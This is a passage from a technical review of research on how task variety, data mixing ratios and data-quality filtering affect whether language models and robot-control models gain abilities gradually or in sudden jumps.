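| The same tasks without adding one | 17% |
| 16 tasks, including adding one | 21% |
| The same 16 tasks, trained for twice as long | 36% |

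Accuracy jumps between four and eight tasks, mostly because of a single closely related task. It fell again with 16 tasks, partly because each task then got less training. The same eight tasks helped little with finding least common multiples (under 1% accuracy) or sorting (zero). The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only three networks per setting and they differed widely, but the effect of the related task is clear.

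Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical version of this limit in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. They point out that researchers use "task diversity" to mean either the number of tasks of one kind or the number of different kinds. For a simplified one-layer network, they prove that in-context learning extends to new combinations of the training tasks but no further. For example, if every training task gives the eighth input a weight of zero, a million more such tasks will not teach the network to use that input.

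Mixing kinds of task can also make a jump happen earlier in training. When a small transformer learned three kinds of regression together, its error stayed flat for a shorter time than when it learned any of them alone. In the accompanying mathematical model, the flat stretch is the time the network takes to learn what the tasks have in common.

In language, the relevant variety may be grammatical. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) studied small transformers that translate sentences into logical notation. In one test, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects during training, and the network then has to interpret them as subjects. Moisio and colleagues attribute failures on such tests to low type diversity, meaning that the training sentences use too few different rules for building a phrase, rather than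 to the transformer design, which earlier researchers had blamed. "A cat on a mat" follows a different rule from "a cat", but "the mice" follows the same one, so adding nouns doesn't help.

Adding more ways of building noun phrases improved the networks' test results. Across the datasets, including more than a hundred variants of a simpler command language, type diversity correlated with success on both words and whole phrases in new positions. This correlation is evidence that variety matters, but it is consistent with either a gradual or a sudden gain.

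### Robots that learn from human video

The closest thing to a variety threshold outside artificial problems comes from robotics. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, examines when a robot-control model can learn from recordings of people, whose hands look and move differently from robot arms. The study used π0.5, Physical Intelligence's model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

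They pretrained five versions of the model on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task. A sixth version also had data from other kinds of robot. They then trained each version further, once with robot data alone and once with human video added. For each version, the difference between the two scores measures how much the model learned from the human video.

Human video brought no benefit at 0% and 25% pretraining diversity but clear gains at 75% and 100%, and data from other robots increased those gains further. With the full pretraining mix, success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The model also learned from human video to sort eggs by colour, a task absent from the robot data. Its sorting accuracy rose from 57%, little better than random placement, to 78%. Kareer and colleagues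 describe this as transfer that emerges past a "critical threshold" of pretraining diversity.

The gains are real, but the threshold is less certain. Each score comes from 20 to 40 trials. For tasks that the robot either completes or fails, such as the spice rack, the standard error of the difference between two scores can be 11 to 16 percentage points. A modest benefit at 25% could easily have gone unnoticed, so a gradual rise would also fit the results.

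The cause may be the quantity of data rather than its variety. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) attributes the effect to growth in both the quantity and the diversity of the robot data. To separate the two, the company would need to pretrain another model on the same amount of data, drawn from only a quarter of the scenes and tasks.

The egg task shows that whether a model benefits from one kind of data can depend on another. Without human video, performance stopped improving after about 60% of the pretraining data, but it kept rising when human video was included. A developer who tested only the version without video would have concluded that more robot data wouldn't help with this task.

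Other robot studies show both gradual and sharp gains. In *The Imitator Game* (2026), success on unseen tasks mostly rose steadily as the number of pretraining tasks increased from 15 to 45, although one set of simulated tests stayed near zero throughout. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) reports smooth gains in handling fruit but a much sharper rise in folding clothes. That experiment used progressively larger subsets of the robot data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of variety either.

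The kind of variety also matters for robots. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compares training on one object in up to 16 scenes with training on up to eight objects in one scene each. More scenes raised success in unfamiliar scenes by 31 to 37 percentage points, depending on the training method. But with unfamiliar objects, the robot's success fell below its original level under both methods, and it recovered under only one as the number of scenes grew.

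### Reinforcement learning on many tasks

Tasks are easier to count in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, than in pretraining itself. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes successful answers more likely. Each type of problem, with its own generator and checker, is called an environment.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced 400 environments, including sorting, Sudoku and integration. The researchers kept 50 for testing and trained language models on sets of up to 256 of the others. Performance on the unseen environments improved consistently as the training sets grew, and the paper reports no threshold. When the researchers then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on all 400, its average on six other reasoning tests rose by 3.4 percentage points. Continuing its original training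 raised the average by only 0.5 points, with more than three times as much compute. The difficulty of the new environments was also adjusted to the model, so variety was not the only difference between the two kinds of training.

Smaller comparisons also found gradual gains. In *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the second step added only 10 environments and the first added 25. *Forge* (2026) reports a score of 53.6 on unfamiliar tests after training on ten tasks and 53.0 after training on three, even though each of the ten had less than a third as much data. The difference is tiny, but the extra variety at least made up for the smaller amount of data per task. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026)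 found that 20,000 artificial problems from four environments improved mathematics scores more than 25,000 real programming problems did, but the two sets differed in source as well as variety.

All of these studies started with models that had some general problem-solving ability. Pretraining had exposed the models to an enormous range of tasks, so before reinforcement learning began, they may already have passed any threshold like the one Raventós and colleagues found. This is hard to check without a count of the tasks in web text.

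Even so, a gradual average can hide sudden changes on individual tasks. In *InternBootcamp* (2025), models were trained on 8, 32, 128 or 512 tasks, and their performance rose roughly linearly with the number of tasks. But a 7-billion-parameter model made no progress on three tasks when trained on each one alone. When trained on a mixture of 512 tasks that included those three, it improved sharply on them after about 300 steps.

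Reinforcement learning can stall in this way when a model almost never succeeds, because it has almost no correct answers to learn from. Practice on the other tasks may have taught the model enough to produce its first correct answers, which it could then learn from. The three tasks were part of the training mixture, so this result doesn't show that the model can solve new tasks. The comparison is between training on one task and training on 512, so the number of additional tasks the model needed could be anywhere in between.

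## Does a subject need a minimum share of the training data to be learned?

When a training run covers hundreds of tasks, each task gets a small share of the data, and in pretraining most facts and skills get a far smaller share. If a source's share of the data (its mixing ratio, r) must pass a threshold before a model learns from it, changing the proportions of the text could produce an emergent jump in a model of fixed size, with no extra tokens or compute.

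### Sixty verbs at chosen frequencies

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) varied how often individual words appeared. They trained copies of BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words, from scratch on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested whether the models chose the verb form that agrees with the subject, as in "the dog runs" and "the dogs run".

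The researchers picked 60 verbs, removed every sentence that contained them, and then put back enough for each verb form to appear a set number of times. They tested nine settings, from one appearance to 10,000. The model's size stayed the same, and the total amount of text changed by less than 1%.

Errors on the 60 verbs fell with each increase in frequency. The model had learned the agreement rule from other verbs, since it usually chose the correct form even for subjects and verbs that had never appeared together in training. But for rare verbs, it had not learned which form was singular. Wei, Garrette and colleagues estimate that it needed 10 to 100 examples of a verb to learn this, although one clear sentence contains enough information.

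However, when the researchers held the frequency of one form of a verb constant and made the other form more common, the model made more errors on the first. Its internal activity still distinguished singular from plural, but it tended to produce the more common form. So how well a model uses a word can depend on the rest of the training text, even if the number of examples of that word stays the same.

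### Biographies mixed into web text

The main evidence for a threshold in r comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They wrote short biographies of invented people, giving each person a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and varied the wording each time a biography appeared. They mixed these biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a collection of more than a trillion tokens of web text, and trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixtures.

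Each model had to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and only the exact answer counted as correct. Guessing scores 0.44% on average. The table shows results for a 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens from a mixture that included 320,000 biographies.

| Mixing ratio of the biographies | Average accuracy over three seeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 15% | 0.4% |
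| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The model recalls almost nothing when r is 25% or lower. Above that, each 5-point increase in r raises accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 3.1 points, so chance had little effect on where the rise began.

A 410-million-parameter model, trained on a larger set of 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero up to r = 30% and reached 80% at r = 40%. No ratio in between was tested, so the results don't show how abrupt the rise was. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps, but they were trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively. That is very little for models of this size, and fully trained ones might behave differently.

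Recall also jumped as model size increased. With the mixing ratio r fixed, recall of the 320,000 biographies stayed near zero up to a certain number of parameters and then rose above 60%. The lower the ratio, the larger the model had to be before recall rose.

### More exposures at the same share

Raising r in a run of fixed length also makes the model see each biography more often. At 10%, a 32-billion-token run goes through the 320,000 biographies about 100 times, and at 45% about 450 times. The jump might therefore come from the number of exposures rather than the share.

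Gu and colleagues ruled this out with further runs of the 70-million-parameter model. They trained longer at low ratios so that every model was trained on each biography the same number of times, about 400.

| Mixing ratio | Tokens processed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 billion | 0.5% |
| 40% | 32 billion | 39.7% |
| 80% | 16 billion | 87.1% |

The model that recalled the most had the least training. An even longer run at a 20% share lasted 512 billion tokens, and accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. The 410-million-parameter model also failed at 20% when the researchers trained it four times as long.

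They then measured how many training steps the smaller model needed to reach a given accuracy. Above r = 40%, the number of steps grew in proportion to 1/r, so halving the share doubled the steps. Below 40%, it grew much faster. An exponential curve fitted to shares of 30% and above implies that going from 40% to 30% multiplies the steps by about 3.5, compared with 1.3 if they were still proportional to 1/r. At 25%, the model needed more than twice as many steps as the curve predicted.

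*Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) gives a milder theoretical rule for training on a mixture of real and synthetic text, in which the sample size needed to learn rare knowledge is inversely proportional to the share of real text. Under this rule, a developer could make up for a low share by collecting more data. The biography results agree with the rule only at high ratios.

No experiment can show that a model would never learn the biographies when they make up 20% of the training data. After 512 billion tokens, a strict minimum share looks the same as a required training time that grows explosively as their share falls, and the difference hardly matters to a developer with a limited budget.

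### Calculation as well as recall

Recalling a birthplace only takes memory, so Gu and colleagues also tested a skill. They took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points. When they mixed this collection into web text, performance again jumped as either model size or the mixing ratio increased.

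The model can't have got these answers by memorisation alone. There are 99 million possible problems, and at a mixing ratio of 40% the model was trained on fewer than 3.5 million different ones, yet it solved 60% of new problems. In another task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples. But in both experiments the mixing ratio, r, is the share of the whole mathematical collection. The examples are only part of that collection, so 40% isn't the share that slope problems themselves need.

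All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the jumps either, since validation loss showed them too.

### Why the facts become worth storing together

The small model probably has plenty of room for the biographies, so a lack of capacity is probably not the explanation. Given the number of possible dates, cities and so on, each biography contains about 46 bits of information, or about 15 million bits for 320,000 people. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the small model's 70 million parameters can hold about 140 million bits.

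Gu and colleagues propose that the model doesn't learn the biographies because other training data takes up this space. Their theory describes an ideal learner that can store a limited number of bits and uses them to minimize its average loss. It first stores whatever lowers the loss most per bit.

In an invented example, all the biographies together take up 10 million bits, and each of those bits lowers the loss by 3 units. The most useful patterns in web text, such as common words and basic grammar, lower the loss by far more per bit. But the reduction shrinks with each further bit of web text, to 5 units after 20 million bits, 3 after 30 million and 2 after 45 million.

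A model with room for 25 million bits does best by using all of them for web text. One with room for 40 million learns 30 million bits of web text and then every biography, because beyond that amount the biographies are a better use of space than more web text. The change is sudden because all the biographies are equally frequent, so they all become worth storing at the same model size.

A higher mixing ratio has the same effect at a fixed model size. If the biographies appear twice as often, each bit of them is worth 6 units, and the model with room for 25 million bits lowers its loss by storing them in place of some web patterns.

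To turn this into a formula, let M be the model's capacity and p the frequency of one fact within the biographies. Storing one more bit about the biographies lowers the total loss by

r × p

For web text, the theory uses the power law from pretraining, in which loss falls as A/M^α. If the model has so far stored only web text, one more bit of it lowers the total loss by

(1 − r) × α × A / M^(α+1)

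The biographies become worth learning when the first quantity exceeds the second. The product r × p is the fact's exposure frequency in the whole mixture. As long as r is small, the factor (1 − r) hardly matters, and the threshold frequency is

f_thres ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

So the threshold applies to how often each fact appears, not to the subject's total share of the training data. For the 70-million-parameter model, a 30% share (r = 30%) divided among 320,000 people gives each biography about one millionth of the training tokens. A subject with a hundredth as many facts would reach the same frequency per fact with a 0.3% share.

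The theory also predicts a steeper rise than the experiment showed. If the model can hold 140 million bits and starts storing biographies at r = 25%, the same formulas predict that it will store all of them by about r = 28%. In the experiment, the model recalled 7% of the details at r = 30% and 58% at r = 45%. Limited training may explain the difference, because the theory assumes that the model has already found the best use of its capacity.

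### Rarer facts for larger models

Researchers can test one of the formula's predictions without knowing how many bits a model holds. Gu and colleagues first measured how loss on web text falls with model size and got α = 0.283, so the formula predicts an exponent of 1.283 for the threshold frequency.

They then made a set of 10,000 biographies, some appearing much more often than others, and made the whole set 1% of the training mix. For each model size, they found the frequency at which recall dropped below 80%. Plotted against model size on logarithmic axes, these frequencies formed a straight line with a slope of magnitude 1.152, somewhat smaller than predicted.

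The predicted exponent implies that a model ten times larger learns facts about 19 times rarer, since 10^1.283 is about 19. If a fact must make up one token in a million for the smaller model to learn it, one in 19 million is enough for the larger model. The fitted slope gives a factor of about 14. Both factors are greater than ten, so the threshold frequency falls faster than model size grows.

The runs with equally frequent biographies fit the formula less well. The 410-million-parameter model was about six times the size of the small one and had four times as many biographies to learn. Its threshold should have been about 40% of the small model's under the predicted exponent, or a mixing ratio of roughly 10–12%, but it was above 30%. The formula may describe changes in the threshold better within one kind of mixture than across different kinds.

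### Facts from the real world

Gu and colleagues tested real facts with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions whose answers come from Wikidata, a public database. They could not count how often each fact appeared in a commercial model's training text, so they used the monthly views of the matching Wikipedia article instead. A model's threshold was the lowest popularity above which it got at least 60% of the questions right.

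Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power of model size, although the slope differed between families. The researchers also used the relationship in reverse to estimate the size of models whose developers have not disclosed it. They estimated that GPT-4 has 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) also estimates a model's size from the obscure facts it can recall.

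The PopQA result supports the claim that larger models know rarer facts, but it is poor evidence of a jump. Even a curve that rises very gradually with popularity crosses 60% somewhere.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's accuracy on a topic changes with the topic's frequency in the training text. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the papers existed and whether the details were right. They used the number of scholarly works about each topic, which ranged from 32 to about 1.2 million, as a stand-in for its frequency.

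Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the quality of the references rose along a smooth S-shaped curve with model size and topic frequency, which together explained 60% of the variation. In the fitted formula, having ten times as many works on a topic improved quality about as much as doubling the model's size.

Individual answers also improved gradually. The smaller models often named a real paper but got the year or the journal wrong. Llama 3.1 produced fully correct references 30% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 63% with 70 billion and 72% with 405 billion.

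These results don't exclude a threshold for each fact. If each paper has its own threshold, an average over papers with very different frequencies would still rise smoothly. The papers that the 8-billion-parameter model recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. The larger model evidently recalled more of the less-cited papers, as the theory predicts. But Smith and colleagues could not vary the training data, and models of different sizes also differ in other ways.

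### Recalling more after discarding some

The theory implies that if a source has too many facts for its share of the training data, removing some makes the rest more frequent and may raise them above the threshold. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-parameter model at r = 20%, where it had recalled almost none of the 1.28 million biographies.

| Biographies kept | Share of the full set | Accuracy on the full set |
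|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 100% | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 25% | 23.5% |

With a quarter of the biographies, the model recalled nearly everything it could, since it had no way to know about the people left out. Accuracy was highest with just over half of them. When the number of distinct biographies rose 11%, from 720,000 to 800,000, accuracy fell from 39.8% to 1.2%. This is the sharpest change in the study, and it runs against the usual expectation that more distinct data improves recall.

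This result also agrees with the theory. For a given model, the threshold share depends on how many biographies it is divided among. If the threshold is 20% for 720,000 to 800,000 biographies, it should be about 29–31% for the full set. The experiment placed it between 30% and 40%. The researchers ran each of these settings only once because a run of this size takes about 256 hours on an A100 chip.

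Real biographies showed the same effect. Gu and colleagues took the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, with ten paraphrases of each, and made them 10% of the text in a further stage of training. When they kept only a random half of the people, the model learned four times as many birth dates. When they instead kept everyone and added very short versions, with only name, birth date and occupation, it learned up to twenty times as many. The short versions state each fact in fewer tokens, so each fact appears more often in the same amount of text. Filtering a whole corpus could similarly raise the frequency of what remains.

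The alternative, raising r, harms other abilities. At 30%, the 410-million-parameter model's average on five general tests dropped by 2.1 percentage points, and the model still recalled almost no biographies.

Later work on selecting facts suggests the same. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) reports that models store fewer facts than their capacity allows whenever the training data contains more information than they can store, and that the shortfall grows when some facts are much more frequent than others. Ye, Feldman and Talwar used training loss to decide which facts to drop from the training data. A model with 110 million parameters then memorised 1.3 times as many facts as with ordinary training, and matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on all the data.

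### A country's size and a missing shortcut

In November 2026, Chan, Huang and colleagues published a partial replication, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They trained models with 163 million parameters to identify which of two countries is larger. They mixed artificial sentences containing the right answers into natural text, at 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of a fixed total of 1.1 billion tokens, and used three seeds for each percentage.

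At 0% and 0.01%, the models never learned to compare the areas. At 0.1%, they began to after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1%, within the first 1,000. Chan and colleagues conclude that the task needs a critical density of examples and cite the biography experiments as an earlier case.

The threshold is hundreds of times lower than for the biographies. That makes sense if it depends on how often each fact appears, because there are only about 215 countries and territories to learn. But this experiment doesn't separate the effect of the examples' share of the data from the effect of their number. At a share of 0.01%, the examples total about 110,000 tokens, too few to mention even half of the 23,000 possible pairs of countries. The models may have seen too few examples, and none of the runs tested whether longer training at the same share would have helped.

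Before they learned the task, the models at first tended to choose whichever country the training text had mentioned more often, then favoured the one in a particular position in the question. With too few examples, they kept choosing by position until the end of training. Chan and colleagues suggest that below the critical density, learning the real comparison would lower the loss too little to displace these shortcuts. BERT's habit of producing the more common verb form was a similar shortcut.

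How often the text mentioned each country also mattered. When the researchers evened out these frequencies, the models relied less on them early on and learned the task sooner.

### Limited space or forgetting between exposures?

The knapsack theory describes the best use of a model's capacity but doesn't explain how training reaches it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that small models fail on rare tasks because they forget them between exposures. Each example of a rare task slightly improves the network's performance on it, but training on common text changes the same parameters and undoes the progress before the next example arrives.

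To test this, they inserted two artificial tasks into ordinary pretraining text for OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. One task was to compare two symbols according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. Larger models learned both tasks at frequencies where smaller ones failed, and could solve examples they had not seen in training.

They then kept the frequency of the comparison task constant and changed only the spacing. Some models got one example in every batch of text, while others got 100 examples together in every hundredth batch. The models with the longest gaps learned the task less well. The knapsack theory can't explain this, because the task's overall frequency and the value of storing it were the same.

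Measurements inside the networks are also consistent with forgetting. In a model with 20 million parameters, the updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction of change the rare task needed, but in a model with a billion parameters there was almost no overlap.

Forgetting could explain much of the biography result. At r = 20%, about 160 million tokens of training pass between two appearances of the same person, and a small model might forget everything it learned from one appearance before the next, even after 3,000 appearances. At r = 45%, the gap is 71 million tokens. Discarding some biographies also shortens the gap.

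One result from Gu and colleagues complicates this. They doubled and halved the batch size, the number of passages in each update, which changes the number of updates between two appearances of the same person but not the number of tokens. The results hardly changed. If each update erased a fixed part of what the model had learned, larger batches should have helped noticeably, but they did slightly worse if anything.

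Competition for space and forgetting are easier to combine into one explanation than to separate. Huang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network, the best solution keeps the features with the highest product of frequency and usefulness, much as in the knapsack problem. The network can temporarily learn a rare feature below the cutoff, but training on common tasks eventually replaces it. Competition for space would then set the threshold, and forgetting during ordinary training would remove the features below it.

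### Subjects with common and rare facts

The invented biographies all have the same form, the same amount of information and, in the main experiments, the same frequency, while real subjects vary in all three. Gu and colleagues point out that Wikipedia contains both simple facts and scientific theories, which probably have different thresholds, so the jump may be hard to see when a developer mixes a source like Wikipedia into web text. They still expect a jump for single facts and procedures.

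*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) offers a theory of how the blurring could work. Here too, sources compete for a model's limited capacity, but the skills within each source range from very common to very rare. The model learns the skills above some frequency cutoff and misses the rest. Raising a source's share lowers its cutoff slightly, so the average loss on that source falls smoothly even though each skill is either learned or not. Formulas built on this idea predicted the loss on real mixtures more accurately than earlier formulas did.

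A chemistry collection, for example, might mention the formula for water thousands of times and the boiling point of an obscure solvent twice. Each doubling of chemistry's share of the training data would bring a few more facts over the threshold, and exam scores would rise gradually. A table of 50,000 solvents, each listed once in the same format, would behave more like the biographies, and a small increase in its share could take a model from knowing almost none of them to knowing most.

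This also affects trials with small models. Gu and colleagues warn that a model below the threshold gains nothing from a source that would help a larger one. However, *Olmix* (2026) found that whole mixtures ranked in much the same order when tested on models with as few as 15 million parameters as on models with a billion.

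## Does cleaner data cause jumps, or move them to smaller models?

Developers often filter a corpus before training, replacing pages they consider worthless with better ones while keeping the number of training tokens the same. Better text is one possible reason that PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version outperformed larger models on 14 tasks.

Cleaner data could affect sudden capability jumps in two ways. Performance might jump as data quality rises, even with the same network and number of training tokens. For example, a model would fail a test if 60% of its training text were usable but pass if 70% were. Or the jump might still come from adding parameters or compute, but cleaner data would let it happen in a smaller model or with less compute.

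Researchers need to test many levels of data quality at one model size to find a jump as quality improves. They need only two corpora to test whether better text moves a threshold, but each corpus needs a series of models or checkpoints to show where performance rises above chance. Many comparisons use only two or three corpora and one model size, which isn't enough for either test.

### How a quality filter works

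Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so developers judge a small sample of pages and train a program to imitate those judgements. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, did this for FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection of web text. They used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, focusing on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. They then trained a program that needs much less computing power to predict these scores, and ran it on the whole collection. The pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

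Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used a different standard of quality for their corpus, DCLM-Baseline. Their examples of good text were 100,000 instructions with answers and 100,000 popular explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They trained a simple classifier to distinguish these from ordinary web pages by their words and word pairs, then kept the 10% of pages most similar to the good examples.

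Scores depend heavily on which texts serve as the good examples. When these were Wikipedia articles, a model trained on the selected text scored 27.0% on MMLU, compared with 29.2% when they were instructions and explanations. A mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit gave 24.4%, no better than guessing, but it beat Wikipedia alone on an average of 22 other tests. A corpus can therefore be better for one test and worse for another. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in picking training text.

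*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) questions whether these classifiers recognise good text at all. It argues that they favour the text least like the unfiltered web, even among the good examples. Filters also change the balance of subjects. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu has more text about history and education than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel. If a model gains an ability after filtering, it may be because some subject has passed its minimum share of the data rather than because the text is cleaner.

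Cleaning can even make a corpus worse. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across 96 snapshots of the web, starting with the newest, they deleted about 90% of one snapshot from 2013. The remaining 10% contained more adverts and keyword lists than the deleted part, and a model trained on it did worse.

### Filtered and unfiltered text at equal compute

The table compares models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. The figures for 8 billion parameters come from *Nemotron-CC* (2024), some of them as quoted in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025). The figures for 3 billion come from *FLUX* (2026). Scores are comparable only within a group, because training and testing methods differ between the studies.

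| Parameters | Tokens | Training text | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 350 billion | FineWeb | 33% |
| | | FineWeb-Edu | 37% |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | Web text cleaned by rules | 25.5% |
| | | The same, filtered by Li and colleagues' classifier | 38.3% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | FineWeb-Edu | 42.9% |
| | | DCLM-Baseline | 53.4% |
| | | Best part of Nemotron-CC | 59.0% |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | FineWeb | 29.9% |
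| | | DCLM-Baseline | 32.0% |
| | | FLUX | 32.1% |

Most of these gains are improvements in an existing ability. Training on FineWeb-Edu also raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The model needed only 38 billion tokens to reach 33.6% on MMLU, more than the FineWeb model scored after 350 billion. A model trained on Matrix, the next best public corpus on this test, took about 300 billion tokens to reach the same score. But Penedo and colleagues chose their tests because small models score above chance on them and improve steadily, so their study was unlikely to reveal a jump.

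The 6.9-billion-parameter pair looks more like a jump. The model trained without the classifier scored at chance, while the one trained with it scored 13 points higher. Both models used text from the same source and the same training settings. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the difference, because when Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with MMLU and trained a similar model for twice as long, its score did not fall.

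The size of the gain depends on the training settings, however. With a lower learning rate and stronger weight decay, the same filter raised the score only from 25.4% to 29.2%. Li and colleagues also tried milder versions of the filter with these settings:

| Share of pages kept | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| All | 25.4% |
| Best 20% | 24.2% |
| Best 15% | 27.2% |
| Best 10% | 29.2% |

The score stays near chance and then rises by 2 or 3 points per step. This could be the beginning of an emergent jump, but the rise is too small to tell. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly study variation between runs. These results also don't show what keeping the best 5% or 2% would have done.

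Newer experiments extend these comparisons but have not found a threshold in data quality. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports gains on eight tests from training models on 172 billion filtered tokens instead of a random sample of the same size. Training on FLUX instead of DCLM-Baseline raised the score on the harder ARC questions by 2.9 points but barely changed the MMLU score. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), a model with 402 million parameters scored 56% on the easier ARC questions after training on FineWeb-Edu and 51% after training on DCLM-Baseline. Although FineWeb-Edu helped on this easier test, the model trained on it scored 24.2% on the harder MMLU, no better than chance.

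### Adding noise in measured steps

Researchers can control quality more finely by damaging clean text. Subramanyam and Chen trained a small language model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the passages corrupted. They corrupted each passage by replacing half of its tokens with random ones, and ran every combination three times.

Loss on held-out text rose smoothly as the noise increased, with no sign of a threshold. The results fit an extended version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula:

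L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

Q is the share of passages left intact. The fitted exponents were about 0.396 for β and 0.401 for γ. These are almost equal, so the loss depends roughly on D × Q, the amount of intact text. Corrupted passages therefore neither help nor hurt much, and training on a corpus with half its passages corrupted gives about the same loss as training on the intact half alone.

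In a similar experiment on translation, the noise was blanking out half the tokens in a passage, and the exponents were about 0.25 and 0.17. By that fit, a corpus with half its passages damaged is worth about 62% as much as a clean one. The model could apparently still learn something from the damaged translations.

*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) also found that noise had a mild effect. Adding 5% random noise raised loss by only 0.2%. Even with 20%, training did not collapse and loss continued to fall.

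These experiments make a sudden change in loss unlikely over the range tested, but an ability can still appear only above a certain level of data quality. Suppose, as in the earlier example with tokens, that an ability appears once the penalties for limited size and limited data add up to less than 0.5. If the size penalty is 0.2 and the data penalty on clean text is 0.25, the total is 0.45 and the model has the ability. Corruption raises the data penalty to 0.25/Q^0.4, which reaches 0.3 when Q is about 0.63. The ability would then disappear once more than about 37% of the passages were corrupted, even though the loss had risen smoothly.

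Testing this would require scoring abilities at each noise level, but Subramanyam and Chen measured only loss. Their network was also probably too small to do well on tests such as MMLU.

Random tokens are also a crude imitation of bad web text. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) mentions text that developers usually filter out, such as templated listings, repeated boilerplate and fragments of adverts. A model can learn the patterns in this text, so it may compete with useful text for the network's capacity in a way that random tokens don't.

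### Does better text move the threshold?

Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on two corpora for two lengths of time, which comes closer to locating a threshold:

| Tokens processed | MMLU score with FineWeb-Edu | MMLU score with DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 140 billion | 26.3% | 38.3% |
| 280 billion | 37.3% | 50.8% |

With FineWeb-Edu, the model was still close to chance at 140 billion tokens and took 280 billion to reach about the score that the DCLM-Baseline model had at 140 billion. On these figures, DCLM-Baseline roughly halves the tokens needed. Li and colleagues also list Falcon, another 7-billion-parameter model, which scored only 27.4% after a trillion tokens. Its text came largely from RefinedWeb, a corpus cleaned with rules instead of a quality classifier, but Falcon's design and training also differed.

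Much of this difference comes from how the test was scored. In the results above, the model had to pick a letter from A to D. When Li and colleagues instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to the written-out answers, the two models trained on 280 billion tokens did about equally well. Some models with about a billion parameters also scored above chance this way, although all models of that size had scored around 25%, or chance, when picking letters.

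The model trained on FineWeb-Edu may therefore have learned about as many facts as the one trained on DCLM-Baseline but been worse at answering multiple-choice questions with a letter. DCLM-Baseline's filter selects pages that resemble questions with answers, which could have helped its model with that format. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Llama 3.1 scored 75.2% on MMLU when it could look up passages in FineWeb-Edu and 74.5% with DCLM-Baseline. The useful facts seem to be about equally available in both datasets, which supports this explanation.

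The ranking of the two corpora can reverse. Ben Allal and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu gave higher scores than DCLM-Baseline on MMLU and ARC, while DCLM-Baseline did better on two common-sense tests. Their trials used a smaller model and apparently scored the written-out answers, which may explain why their ranking differed.

### Training on the test task

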